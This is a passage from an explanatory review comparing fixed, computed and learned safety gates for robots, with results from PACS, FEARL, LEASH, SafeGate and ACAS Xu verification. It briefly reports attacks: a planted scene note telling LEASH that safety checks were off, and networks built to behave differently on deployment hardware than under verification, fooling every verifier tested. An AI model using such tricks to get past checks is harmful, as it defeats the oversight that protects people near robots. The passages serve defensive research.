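Römer and colleagues also compared PACS with a gate based on a control barrier function. In the sorting task, the robot completed 43% of runs with the barrier gate and 80% with PACS. In three simulated tasks with a moving ball in the way, it averaged 4% with the barrier gate and 69% with PACS. The barrier gate pushed the arm away from the obstacle into positions that the demonstrations had never covered, and the policy often failed to recover.

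This is a serious drawback of the "smallest possible correction" that control theorists promise. A small change to one command can lead the policy into a situation it has never encountered. But not all barrier gates produce this result. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) put one in front of π0.5, a newer relative of π0, and the success rate fell only from 62.93% to 61.38%. The two studies used different policies and obstacles, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that much depends on how well the policy recovers from a correction. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to improve this recovery by training the policy on more varied demonstrations.

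PACS waits for the obstacle to move, which works for a person reaching across a table. But a box left on the path would block the arm until someone removed it or the policy proposed another route.

### What the proofs depend on

A computed gate can be deterministic, and all four methods come with mathematical proofs. But listing what the gate does row by row is possible only in simple cases. The wall example has two measurements, distance and speed. A table covering 2 metres in steps of a millimetre and 1.5 m/s in steps of a millimetre per second would have three million rows, and a computer could check them all. A seven-joint arm has seven positions and seven speeds. With only 100 values for each, there are 10²⁸ combinations even without obstacles, which is too many to list.

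The proofs avoid the table by using the same kind of argument that showed the example gate never leaves power off without a reset. Engineers need to check this argument only once to cover all states, but its conclusion depends on four things being true while the robot runs.

Computed limits depend on the model being right. If worn brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of the modelled 2 m/s², a robot that the gate allows to approach at 1.23 m/s from half a metre away hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Under the single fixed limit of 0.46 m/s, the robot can hit the wall only if it starts braking in the last 12 centimetres, and from its closest working position it does so at about 0.2 m/s. The fixed limit is stricter than necessary almost everywhere, which leaves a large margin. A computed gate lets the task controller use that margin, so it is no longer there when the model turns out to be wrong. I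 think this is the best argument for fixed limits over computed ones.

The obstacle data have to be right, as Agarwal's gate shows. A vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it, and the gate surrounds it with an ellipsoid and tracks it by camera. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Over six simulated conditions with 624 runs each, the gate cut the share of runs in which the object moved more than a millimetre from 65.62% to 27.27%. On a physical arm, it cut contacts from 11 in 16 runs to 3 in 16. These are large improvements, but a reader told that the gate comes with a proof of safety would expect far fewer failures.

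In one of the conditions, the object slides 30 centimetres across the table. Agarwal measured where the protection was lost:

| Gate and obstacle data | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No gate | 46% |
| Gate, object's position measured only at the start | 30% |
| Gate, object tracked by camera | 22% |
| Gate, exact shape and motion from the simulator | 18% |

Better data helped, but collisions still occurred in 18% of runs with perfect data. The gate relied on other approximations, such as a simplified model of how the arm's links move, and it didn't protect the elbow or upper arm. In six of the 624 runs, the vision-language model named the wrong object, so the gate applied a correct inequality to something that didn't need protecting.

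**The solver has to finish in time.** Agarwal's barrier calculation takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps, well under the 50 milliseconds available at 20 steps per second. But the remaining 1% comes up about every five seconds, and the measurement doesn't prove a maximum time for those steps. Römer and colleagues report a measured average of 0.20 milliseconds for a step of PACS. These measurements make it plausible that the gates are deterministic, but they don't prove it.

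This method works only if some command satisfies every inequality. If two people reach in from opposite sides, one inequality may require the arm to move left and the other may require it to move right, leaving no command that satisfies both. Agarwal's program then carries out the policy's original command and records the event, so the gate provides no protection when the situation is hardest. This may be acceptable in a research prototype, but it would be a strange choice for a product.

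### Error bounds and a stored fallback

Control theorists have a reply to the first two problems, which is to calculate with the worst case instead of the best guess. Suppose engineers can guarantee only that the brakes deliver at least 1.5 m/s² and that the distance measurement is off by no more than 5 centimetres. Half a metre from the wall, the condition becomes

0.1v + v²/3 ≤ 0.45

and the limit falls from 1.23 to 1.02 m/s. A fixed limit needs the same allowances, and it suffers more from them, because they use up most of the room at the closest point. Here is the time for the trip from 2 metres to 0.1 metres again:

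| Gate | Exact brakes and sensor | Worst-case allowances |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed limit | 4.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Two fixed zones | 2.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Computed limit | 1.5 s | 1.7 s |

So a computed gate can include generous allowances and still let the robot move faster than a fixed one would. PACS already accounts for sensor delay, measurement errors, the arm's tracking errors, and limits on people's speed and acceleration. Agarwal lists bounds on perception errors and a term for the hazard's speed as the next steps for the barrier gate.

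The stored stop deals with the other two problems. A reachability gate checks and stores a stopping manoeuvre before the robot takes its next step. If the next calculation runs late or finds no safe way to continue, the robot follows the stored manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues likewise advise giving a barrier gate a backup controller for cases in which the solver finds no solution. A stored stop works for an arm on a table, where standing still is usually safe, but not for robots that cannot stop safely.

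A stored stop also makes part of the gate simple enough to list in full. The calculation only has to report whether a new manoeuvre passed the check before the deadline. The logic that acts on this result needs only a few states, such as following the plan, stopping and standing still, so engineers can write it out as a table. They can run it on separate hardware with its own timer, so that a late result counts as a failed check. The gate can still approve an unsafe manoeuvre if the real brakes or sensors are worse than the calculation assumes.

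## The case for a learned gate

A robot told to put a plastic bag in a baby's crib can carry the bag slowly and gently without touching anything else, so no limit on speed, force or position will stop it. Zhu and colleagues used this request as one of their simulated tests for LEASH, along with versions that replace the bag with a charging cable, an uninflated balloon, an adult's pillow, a box of magnetic beads or a dish of coins. Most people see at once why each request is dangerous, but writing that danger as a formula over measurements is much harder, and the next home will contain objects that the formula's author never thought of.

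Supporters of learned gates argue that a network can learn to recognise such dangers from examples, as people do. They also argue that engineers who want proofs need not take the network on trust, because a small enough network can be analysed.

Both arguments are good, but they apply to different networks. A model that recognises a balloon in a crib typically has hundreds of millions of parameters or more, and current tools can prove very little about it. A network small enough for a proof takes a handful of measurements as input, and engineers can often write limits for those without a network.

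### A small network that reads a few distances

Corsi and colleagues call their design FEARL. A large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. The small network then uses the context and the laser distances to choose an action. The indoor robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward.

The safety rules depend only on the laser distances. For example, if the three leftmost of the eleven rays all measure 0.2 metres or less, the robot must not turn left or drive forward. The network must satisfy this rule for every possible context, so the rule still protects the robot when the large model misreads the scene. Engineers therefore don't need to analyse the large model.

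With two layers of 32 units and 12 context numbers, the indoor network has only about 1,900 parameters. To find where it satisfies the rules, the researchers extended the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). The method treats the set of possible inputs as a box with one dimension per input, and tests the network on 3,500 random points in the box. If the network satisfies the rules at every point, the method certifies the box as safe. If it satisfies them at only some points, the method splits the box and tests the parts, down to a depth of 20 splits. The result is a finite list of regions, a little like the fixed gate's table of rows.

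Unlike the rows, however, the regions come with a margin of error. If 0.5% of a box were unsafe, the probability that all 3,500 points missed the unsafe part would be

0.995³⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 42 million. Even with 4,000 boxes, the chance that a box this bad passes is below one in 10,000. This is what Corsi and colleagues mean when they aim for at most 0.5% errors at 99.99% confidence.

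An unsafe rate of half a percent is high for a safety gate. The indoor robot acts four times a second, so if it met the certified inputs evenly, the guarantee would allow up to one unsafe choice every 50 seconds on average. In practice, a robot meets some inputs far more often than others. One that works in a narrow corridor spends most of its time in a small part of the certified region, and if the unsafe inputs are concentrated there, it could make unsafe choices more often than that.

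In simulation, the researchers measured how often the robot broke a rule or collided, with and without a shield. The shield acts only outside the certified regions, where it replaces any action that breaks a rule:

| Task | Inputs certified | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a dot in a square | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
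| Indoor robot, custom large model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The shield changed only about one step in 88 for SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, but the model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points. As with the barrier gates, a few small interventions can cause a policy to fail its task.

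On a physical wheeled robot, 11 of 18 runs reached the goal both with and without the shield. Five runs ended in a collision without it and none with it. The shield intervened on 7.8% of steps, far more often than in simulation, so the shield, not the learned network, kept the physical robot safe. The certificate for this robot is also weaker than reported. Corsi and colleagues used 100 points per box and give 97.6% confidence in the same 0.5% limit. By the calculation above, a box that was 0.5% unsafe would pass a test of 100 random points about 61% of the time. At 97.6% confidence, 100 points can only show that a single box is at most about 3.7% unsafe.

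A supporter of fixed gates will question the need for the certificate, since the indoor task has only five rules and three actions, and a fixed gate could check every action against every rule in far less than a millisecond. Corsi and colleagues reply that with continuous motions and many rules, finding a safe replacement can take too long for a fast control loop. They add that engineers can use the certificate to see, before deployment, how much of the input space might need the shield. The point about speed may be true of an arm with seven joints, but all the robots in these tests choose among three or four actions.

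The certificate also guarantees nothing in situations the rules don't cover. Each indoor rule applies only when two or three neighbouring rays all measure 0.2 metres or less. The rays are 18 degrees apart, so at that distance the gap between them is about 6 centimetres. A table leg 4 centimetres thick can interrupt only one ray, so the network may drive the robot straight into it without breaking any rule.

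### Learning how near the danger is

A learned gate can also estimate how dangerous an action is and correct it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. The problem was that a robot learning by trial and error has to make mistakes, and some mistakes are unacceptable on real machines.

Their gate watches a quantity c, such as a position or a temperature, that must stay below a limit C. A small network, with a single layer of ten units, looks at the present state and estimates g, the amount by which each unit of action will change c by the next step. The gate then makes the smallest correction that keeps the predicted value within the limit:

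corrected action = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + ga − C) / g²)

Suppose a ball at position 0.85 must not go past 0.9, and the network estimates that each unit of speed will move it by 0.1. The task controller commands a speed of 0.8, which would take the ball to 0.93. The formula gives λ = 0.03 / 0.01 = 3 and a corrected speed of 0.5, which takes the ball to exactly 0.9. Like a barrier gate, this method makes the smallest correction needed, but its model of the machine comes from data.

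Dalal and colleagues trained the small network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside walls. With the gate, the ball or spaceship broke no limits in any of the ten training runs per task. When they instead penalised it for going near the walls, it broke the limits many times with every size of penalty zone they tried.

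These tasks favoured the method because an action's effects showed up within a step or so, only one limit mattered at a time, and the gate started correcting well before the wall. A learned gate with a better test score can be less safe. When the ball repeated a single action throughout each training episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the gate became less safe, because the data covered fewer situations.

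Other researchers train a network to serve as the barrier function h from the previous section. Training checks the conditions on h only at sampled states, so the conditions may fail at states between the samples. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) points out that, with some learned safety certificates, the network also has fewer examples of danger to learn from as the robot gets better at avoiding violations.

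Bouvier and colleagues make a learned controller easier to check by forcing the network to be linear in a buffer zone in front of the limit. If the robot's response were also linear, a network that pushes the robot back at every corner of the zone would do so everywhere inside it, so engineers would only have to check the corners. Real robots are not linear, so the method adds an allowance for the difference, which engineers estimate from measurements. The researchers tested the method in simulation on a pendulum and a seven-joint arm. The method works only for limits that the command affects directly, such as the position of a robot whose speed the controller sets.

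### A learned guardrail around a finished policy

Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, put a learned gate around task controllers that they had already trained and no longer changed. For each proposed action, a network estimates the risk of a collision and a cost for getting into trouble soon. If both are low, the action goes through. At moderate risk, the gate tries similar actions and picks a safer one. At high risk, another learned controller takes over and moves the robot away. All the tests took place in simulation:

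| Task | Runs with a collision, no gate | Runs with a collision, gate | Success, no gate | Success, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7% | 29.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3% | 41.3% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm lifting an object over a wall | 94.0% | 13.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% |

The gate cut collisions in every task with almost no loss in task performance. In both mazes, it also had fewer runs with a collision than a classical method that calculates safe speeds from the geometry, which collided in 39.0% and 50.3% of runs. This supports the view that a network can learn something useful about danger, but a gate that still allows a collision in four runs out of ten is not doing the job of a safety gate. The reaching arm's result of zero collisions also needs careful reading, because Chen and Nan count anything closer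 than 2 centimetres as a collision but report an average closest approach of 1.3 centimetres with the gate. The two figures agree only if they measure the approach from the edge of that 2-centimetre zone.

They also tried Recovery RL, an older learned gate that hands over control whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold. In the wall task, with a threshold of 0.5, the arm collided in 6% of runs but never finished its work. With a threshold of 0.8, it succeeded in 92% of runs and collided in 97.3%. An engineer can work out what a speed limit of 1 metre per second means from the brakes, but has to test a risk threshold of 0.5 on the robot to find out what it means.

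Chen and Nan's gate also keeps learning while the robot works, which can make it worse. It intervenes when the risk is high, and if it prevents a collision, the new data include a high-risk situation in which nothing bad happened. After enough of these, the network may learn to rate such situations as harmless. Chen and Nan compare this to medicine, where the sickest patients are the most likely to get treatment, and successful treatment can make their illness look mild in the records.

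### A large model that scores each action

None of these networks would object to the plastic bag in the crib. For that, LEASH uses a decision model, a large model that looks at camera images and answers a set question with a score instead of free text. A score near 1 means safe. The model serves as three gates:

| Gate | What it judges | Allows if the score is above |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The user's instruction, before any planning | 0.5 |
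| Action | Each action the task controller proposes | 0.5 |
| Commit | Opening the gripper or pouring, just before it happens | 0.3 |

Only the task gate can end a task. If the action gate or the commit gate rejects an action, the task controller has to replan. In one test, the robot has to put a cup of water on a coaster with a laptop in the way. The action gate rejects a route over the laptop, the task controller plans a detour, and the commit gate checks the scene again before the gripper lets go of the cup.

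Zhu and colleagues ran each simulated task three times, which makes 276 runs per setting, and each physical task once. They counted harm and near misses together:

| Task controller | Simulation, no LEASH | Simulation, LEASH | Physical arm, no LEASH | Physical arm, LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
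| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

These are large reductions in a kind of harm that fixed limits can't catch. The sample for the physical arm is small, though. A robot that caused harm in one run out of five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of completing 13 runs without causing any.

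It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gates. LEASH gives the task controller a written policy with 13 safety rules, such as keeping electrical devices out of liquids, and the runs without LEASH had no such policy. The researchers did not test the policy alone, because a full comparison would have taken thousands more runs. Their logs suggest that the policy accounts for much of the improvement. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe requests when it used Jev, the default decision model. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. With OpenAI's Decisions API instead of Jev, the gate blocked about a fifth.

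The action and commit gates look much better. More than 99.9% of the actions they approved for those two task controllers were safe. But strong task controllers rarely propose anything dangerous, so a gate that approved everything might score almost as well. Weaker controllers are a harder test. With GPT-6 Luna in control, 25 to 33 unsafe actions got past the action gate, depending on the decision model, and 13 got past it with Gemini 4 Argon.

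Nobody knows how many false stops these two gates produce, because a rejected action never runs and the researchers could not tell whether it would have caused harm. LEASH may reduce safe completions in tests where the robot has to remember an earlier instruction. GPT-6 Astra completed 30 of 45 such runs safely without LEASH and 22 with it, and GPT-6.1 Sol's count fell from 28 to 22. Either the gates or the written policy could be responsible.

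Each check takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds. This adds little to the length of a run because the task controllers are slow themselves. The average run time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 245 to 249 seconds. But an arm moving at 1 metre per second covers at least 1.5 metres during one check, so LEASH judges a motion before it starts. Once the motion is under way, LEASH checks only gripper openings and pouring, and it does not react if a hand reaches into the arm's path. In the tests with a sudden event, such as a cat jumping into the basket, Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 8 of 45 runs without LEASH and 9 with it.

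Some of the remaining harm came from clumsiness. Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and hit a camera on the arm's wrist. A force or position limit could catch some of these collisions, but LEASH has neither.

### Proving things about a network: ACAS Xu

The best-known attempt to verify a safety network involves ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and a range of times until the two aircraft reach the same height. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

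Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn of 3 degrees per second to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can behave oddly between any two test points.

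*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) aims to cover all the points in between. Each network has 300 units, and each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For any given combination of units passing numbers on and units giving zero, the network is a linear formula that a standard solver can handle. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

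The Reluplex solver avoids most of these combinations. For example, suppose an input lies between 0 and 2, and a unit subtracts 3 from it and replaces any negative result with zero. That unit always gives zero, so the solver can settle it at once. The solver splits a problem into two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

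The researchers stated ten properties and had the solver look for an input that broke each one. Some of the results were:

| Situation | What the network should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | Keep the "clear of conflict" score below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| Intruder directly ahead | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
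| Intruder near, coming from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked |
| Large difference in height | Never advise a strong turn | Timed out |
| Large difference in height, last advice "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample found |

The proofs in the first row took more than four and a half days of computing. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a mismatch with the original table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. Another 35 networks failed a different property, but engineers then decided that the networks' behavior was acceptable, so checking had exposed a wrong requirement, as it did at CERN.

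### What verification tools can handle now

Every year, research teams run their verification tools on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, which still include the ACAS Xu networks. Those networks have 13,000 parameters each, which is now near the small end of the range. The largest network, which classifies photographs, has 138 million.

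A network is on the list because someone proposed a question about it, whether or not a tool can answer that question. Some of the questions about the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. The set also has two vision transformers, which are built like the image-reading part of a modern robot model. Their proposers cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because full-size ones are so hard to verify. The question about them is whether the label they give a tiny picture stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255, and even a proof that it does would not show that the label was right.

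Verification tools can handle learned gates of a modest size. One set of problems in the competition consists of learned safety certificates for control systems, a family that includes barrier functions. These networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. FEARL's small network is about the same size but has 23 inputs, and Corsi and colleagues settled for a statistical guarantee. The version of SmolVLA they used has about 256 million parameters. LEASH relies on large general models, and no one has written down the property that a tool would have to prove about them.

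### From correct outputs to a safe robot

Even if a network is proven to advise a strong right turn when an intruder comes from the left, the two aircraft can still collide. A strong turn takes ten seconds to change the heading by 30 degrees, so the network can meet its requirement at every moment and still give the advice too late or change it halfway through the turn.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore checked an approximation of the whole loop, in which the advice turns the aircraft and the new position leads to new advice. They divided the possible positions and speeds into small cells, started from the cells in which the aircraft collide, and worked backwards to see whether any safe starting point could lead there. When the method could not rule this out, they made the cells smaller. They found cases in which the original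 networks steer the aircraft into a collision. Many researchers had used these early networks to test their verification tools, mostly by checking outputs alone.

A robot has the same problem. FEARL's rules forbid driving towards an obstacle within 0.2 metres, but whether 0.2 metres is enough depends on the robot's speed, its width, and the delay from averaging three to five laser scans. The certificate covers none of these. Engineers must also justify the stopping distance for a fixed gate, but they can usually do so with a formula.

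### Objections and replies

Engineers worry most about out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything in the training data. For a small network, an exact proof can address this worry because it covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that never came up in training. The software can also clip each reading to keep it in that range. But a reading can be in range and still be false. When a laser ray on the FEARL robot returns no valid reading, the software sets it to the maximum, 3 metres, which is the same value the network would receive if the way were clear. A black or shiny surface could cause this, and the robot could drive into it even though the proof was correct. The example fixed gate would treat a missing reading as a fault and stop the robot.

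Large models have no such proof, and their supporters rely on broad training. The evidence is mixed. Chen and Nan's gate still cut the share of runs with a collision from 70% to 44% when they added an unfamiliar wall. LEASH's default task gate judged 81% of requests correctly in simulation with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. On the physical arm, where the camera images were worse, it judged 73% correctly with Astra and 67% with Sol. The physical tests used 15 requests per model, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

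An attacker can also choose inputs to mislead the network. Katz and colleagues looked for small input changes that would alter the advice of one ACAS Xu network at five test points. At one point, they found such a change of size 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025. Proofs like this cover only the neighbourhood of a chosen point, and they could prove robustness in general only for small networks. Zhu and colleagues tried cruder attacks on LEASH, such as a note in the scene saying that safety checks were off. None succeeded with LEASH in place, but they rarely succeeded without it either. The notes were also in plain words, which are much easier to resist than an image optimised against the gate.

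**Retraining voids the proof.** A proof applies to only one set of weights. After retraining ACAS Xu to remove the counterexample, engineers would have to prove all the other properties again. FEARL handles this problem best. Its rules must hold for any context, so a company can replace the large model as often as it likes and keep the certificate, as long as the small network stays the same. If the small network changes too, checking it again takes less than an hour in the simulated tasks. While Chen and Nan's gate keeps learning, a proof about it would be out of date after the first update. A gate that calls an outside company's model has a related problem, since the company may change the model without the robot's owner doing anything.

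The last objection is that many proofs about networks do not fully account for rounding. Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. *TAO* (2025) notes that graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that broke properties a verifier had claimed to prove. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and behave differently on the robot's computer than in the proof. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested.

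Engineers can largely deal with this problem in a small gate. They can run the network on one processor core, always do the additions in the same order, and include a margin for rounding in the proof, as Zaliva and colleagues did for their monitor. A network with about 1,900 parameters is small enough that the loss of speed hardly matters. Networks like those Szász and colleagues built are a danger mainly to a company that gets its gate from a supplier it doesn't trust, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident.

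## The case for learned judgement in front of a fixed gate

A learned gate such as LEASH can recognise that a plastic bag does not belong in a crib, but it takes a second or two and nobody can prove that it will. A fixed-limit gate reacts within milliseconds and engineers can check every row of its table, but the table has no row for bags. Some roboticists therefore want both. Learned components examine the scene and the instruction and flag bad plans, while a fixed component next to the motors has final control over every command.

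### What each part misses on its own

Kim and colleagues make the general case in a position paper, which has no experiments of its own. They go through the places where a designer could put the protection and ask what each one fails to cover:

| Where the protection sits | What it does well | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the task controller, through training | Makes dangerous proposals rarer | Nothing outside the model stops the ones that remain |
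| On motor commands | Enforces limits on collisions, forces and joints | Hazards that depend on meaning, such as handing someone a knife |
| On plans | Catches unwise instructions and plans | Collisions during the motion, and attacks that fool the judging model |
| On people's intentions and trust | Adapts the robot to the people around it | It has no hard means of stopping a dangerous motion |

They also reject using one large learned gate for everything, partly because real-world data contain very few catastrophic failures to learn from.

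Their own design has a decision gate for plans and an action gate for commands. If the decision gate rejects a plan, the task controller has to replan or ask the user what they meant. The action gate checks every command, including those from an approved plan, because a sensible plan can become dangerous when the arm drifts off course or touches something unexpected. Engineers can replace the model in the decision gate without changing the action gate.

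The table is a good argument that one layer is not enough, but it can't show that two layers are enough. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness, which is that the judge and the task controller may both be foundation models trained on much the same data. Suppose the task controller proposes a harmful plan in one task out of 100, and the judge catches nine harmful plans out of ten in a general test. If their mistakes are unrelated, a harmful plan gets through in one task out of 1,000. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the task controller, it may miss nearly all of that controller's harmful plans, and the rate stays close to one in 100.

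A large model also takes time to run, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate apply stricter limits until the decision gate has finished.

### A language model that drafts the rule

Engineers can avoid the delay by using the language model only before the robot starts work. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, prompted a language model to interpret ISO 13849-1 as a senior safety expert would and to extract the quantities for a distance check. Engineers have to verify the result. While the robot runs, an ordinary program tests whether

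distance ≥ maximum relative speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

If a person is closer than a set minimum distance, the robot brakes and cuts its power. In a warning zone farther out it slows down, and beyond that it runs at full speed.

The rule is fixed and simple enough for an engineer to try on the example arm. A person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, and the signal delay is 0.058 seconds, the longest that Huang and colleagues measured. The rule requires 2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 metres. But the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to brake, while the person walks 0.64 metres. The factor of 1.5 adds only 0.1 metres to the arm's braking distance to cover this. The separation formula for the example arm, which includes the distance the person walks during braking, gives 0.99 metres before any margins.

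So the drafted rule would be unsafe for this arm, which shows why the engineers' check matters. An advantage of the method is that anyone with the formula and a calculator can find this mistake in a few minutes, whereas the same mistake in a network's weights might go unnoticed for years.

The language model is not used while the robot runs, but a second learned component is, a neural network that finds people in the camera images. It ran on two small computers, each of which makes its own decision. Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, including one with a partly hidden worker, the time from camera to decision averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds. The longest observed time was 57.66 milliseconds, though this is not a proven maximum.

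They also introduced faults on purpose. The system detected a hung neural-network accelerator in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38. It took 2 seconds to detect a faulty sensor, because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person walks 3.2 metres in that time, so the other computer has to provide the protection. It can do that when a part breaks, but probably not when the first detector misses a person, because both computers run the same design. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the detector missed someone. They describe their prototype as a path towards PL d and do not claim full certification.

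The researchers also tried to recognise unfamiliar objects and strange behaviour, such as a sudden fall. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average scores were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour. Scores this low would produce many false stops or many missed hazards. Both recognition components ran on a separate workstation.

### A language model that lists hazards

Nobody can write rules in advance for every instruction a household robot may receive. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) therefore still use a language model but do not let it make the decision. Their system, SafeGate, handles each instruction before the robot plans anything.

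Suppose someone says "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The language model looks for hazards in the task itself, in the surroundings and in what it knows about the person. For each hazard it notes how severe it is and whether the robot could prevent it. It also lists what it doesn't know, which here includes the daughter's age. The next step matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote, with conditions that would prevent the harm. Fixed rules then decide, and the first line that applies wins:

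| Priority | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A severe hazard that nothing can prevent | Reject |
| 2 | A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Defer |
| 3 | A hazard that matches no template | Defer |
| 4 | Critical information is missing | Defer |
| 5 | A critical hazard that the model is unsure about | Defer |
| 6 | None of these | Authorise |

Deferring usually means asking the user a question, such as how old the daughter is. In line 3, the user first has to add a template to the library.

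If the rules authorise the instruction, SafeGate collects the conditions from the matching templates into a contract. Some conditions must always hold, some must hold before a particular action, and some halt the robot. A solver checks the plan against the contract, and a monitor checks it again during the task. After a halt, the monitor rejects all further actions, so the planner cannot override the halt.

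The list of rules looks much like the one in the example gate, and a person can check it just as easily, but here the answers come from a language model. If the model omits a hazard, no line about hazards applies, and the instruction falls through to line 6.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision step on 230 written tasks. SafeGate used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and so did SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check robots' tasks against constraints:

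| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 12.0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% | Cannot defer |

On its own, GPT-4o accepted no unsafe commands but held up nearly half of the safe ones. With the hazard list and fixed rules around it, the same model accepted most of the safe commands, which is good evidence that the structure helps.

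The last column is less encouraging. The right response to an ambiguous command is to ask for clarification, which SafeGate did in little more than a quarter of cases and GPT-4o alone did in nine out of ten. Obi and colleagues regard SafeGate's lower rate as selective, though they agree that it needs more work. SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, but a system that accepted 3% of such commands would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of the same result. The researchers also wrote both the benchmark and the first set of templates, so the library may fit these tasks better than it would fit those in an unfamiliar home.

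In 30 simulated scenes, SafeGate blocked every task, while RoboGuard let 28 through. However, all 30 tasks were hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have scored the same as SafeGate. For the physical robot, Obi and colleagues describe what happened but give no numbers.

### A belief that changes a distance

A learned component can also change a number in the fixed gate. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a simple rule against hot objects near children might reject the plan halfway through and leave the robot standing with the pan. In their proposal, the learned layer instead sets the action gate's minimum distance from the child to 1.0 metre, although 0.3 would be enough to avoid a collision. The robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down farther away.

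For this to work, the gate has to account for how old the information is. A vision-language model may need a few tenths of a second to classify whether a picture contains a person, and someone can reach in just after the camera took it. Treating every obstacle as a person would stop the robot from getting past a cereal box on the counter, but relying entirely on the latest result would leave only 0.3 metres between the robot and a hand that had just arrived.

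A compromise is to let confidence in the verdict fade. Let p be the gate's belief that a person is there, and set

clearance = 0.3 + 0.7 × p

Suppose a verdict of "no person" sets p to 0.1, and p then rises towards a cautious 0.8 until the next verdict, closing 63% of the remaining gap every second. The clearance starts at 0.37 metres and grows to 0.68 after one second and 0.84 after three. If the model crashes, the robot keeps its distance even if nobody detects the crash.

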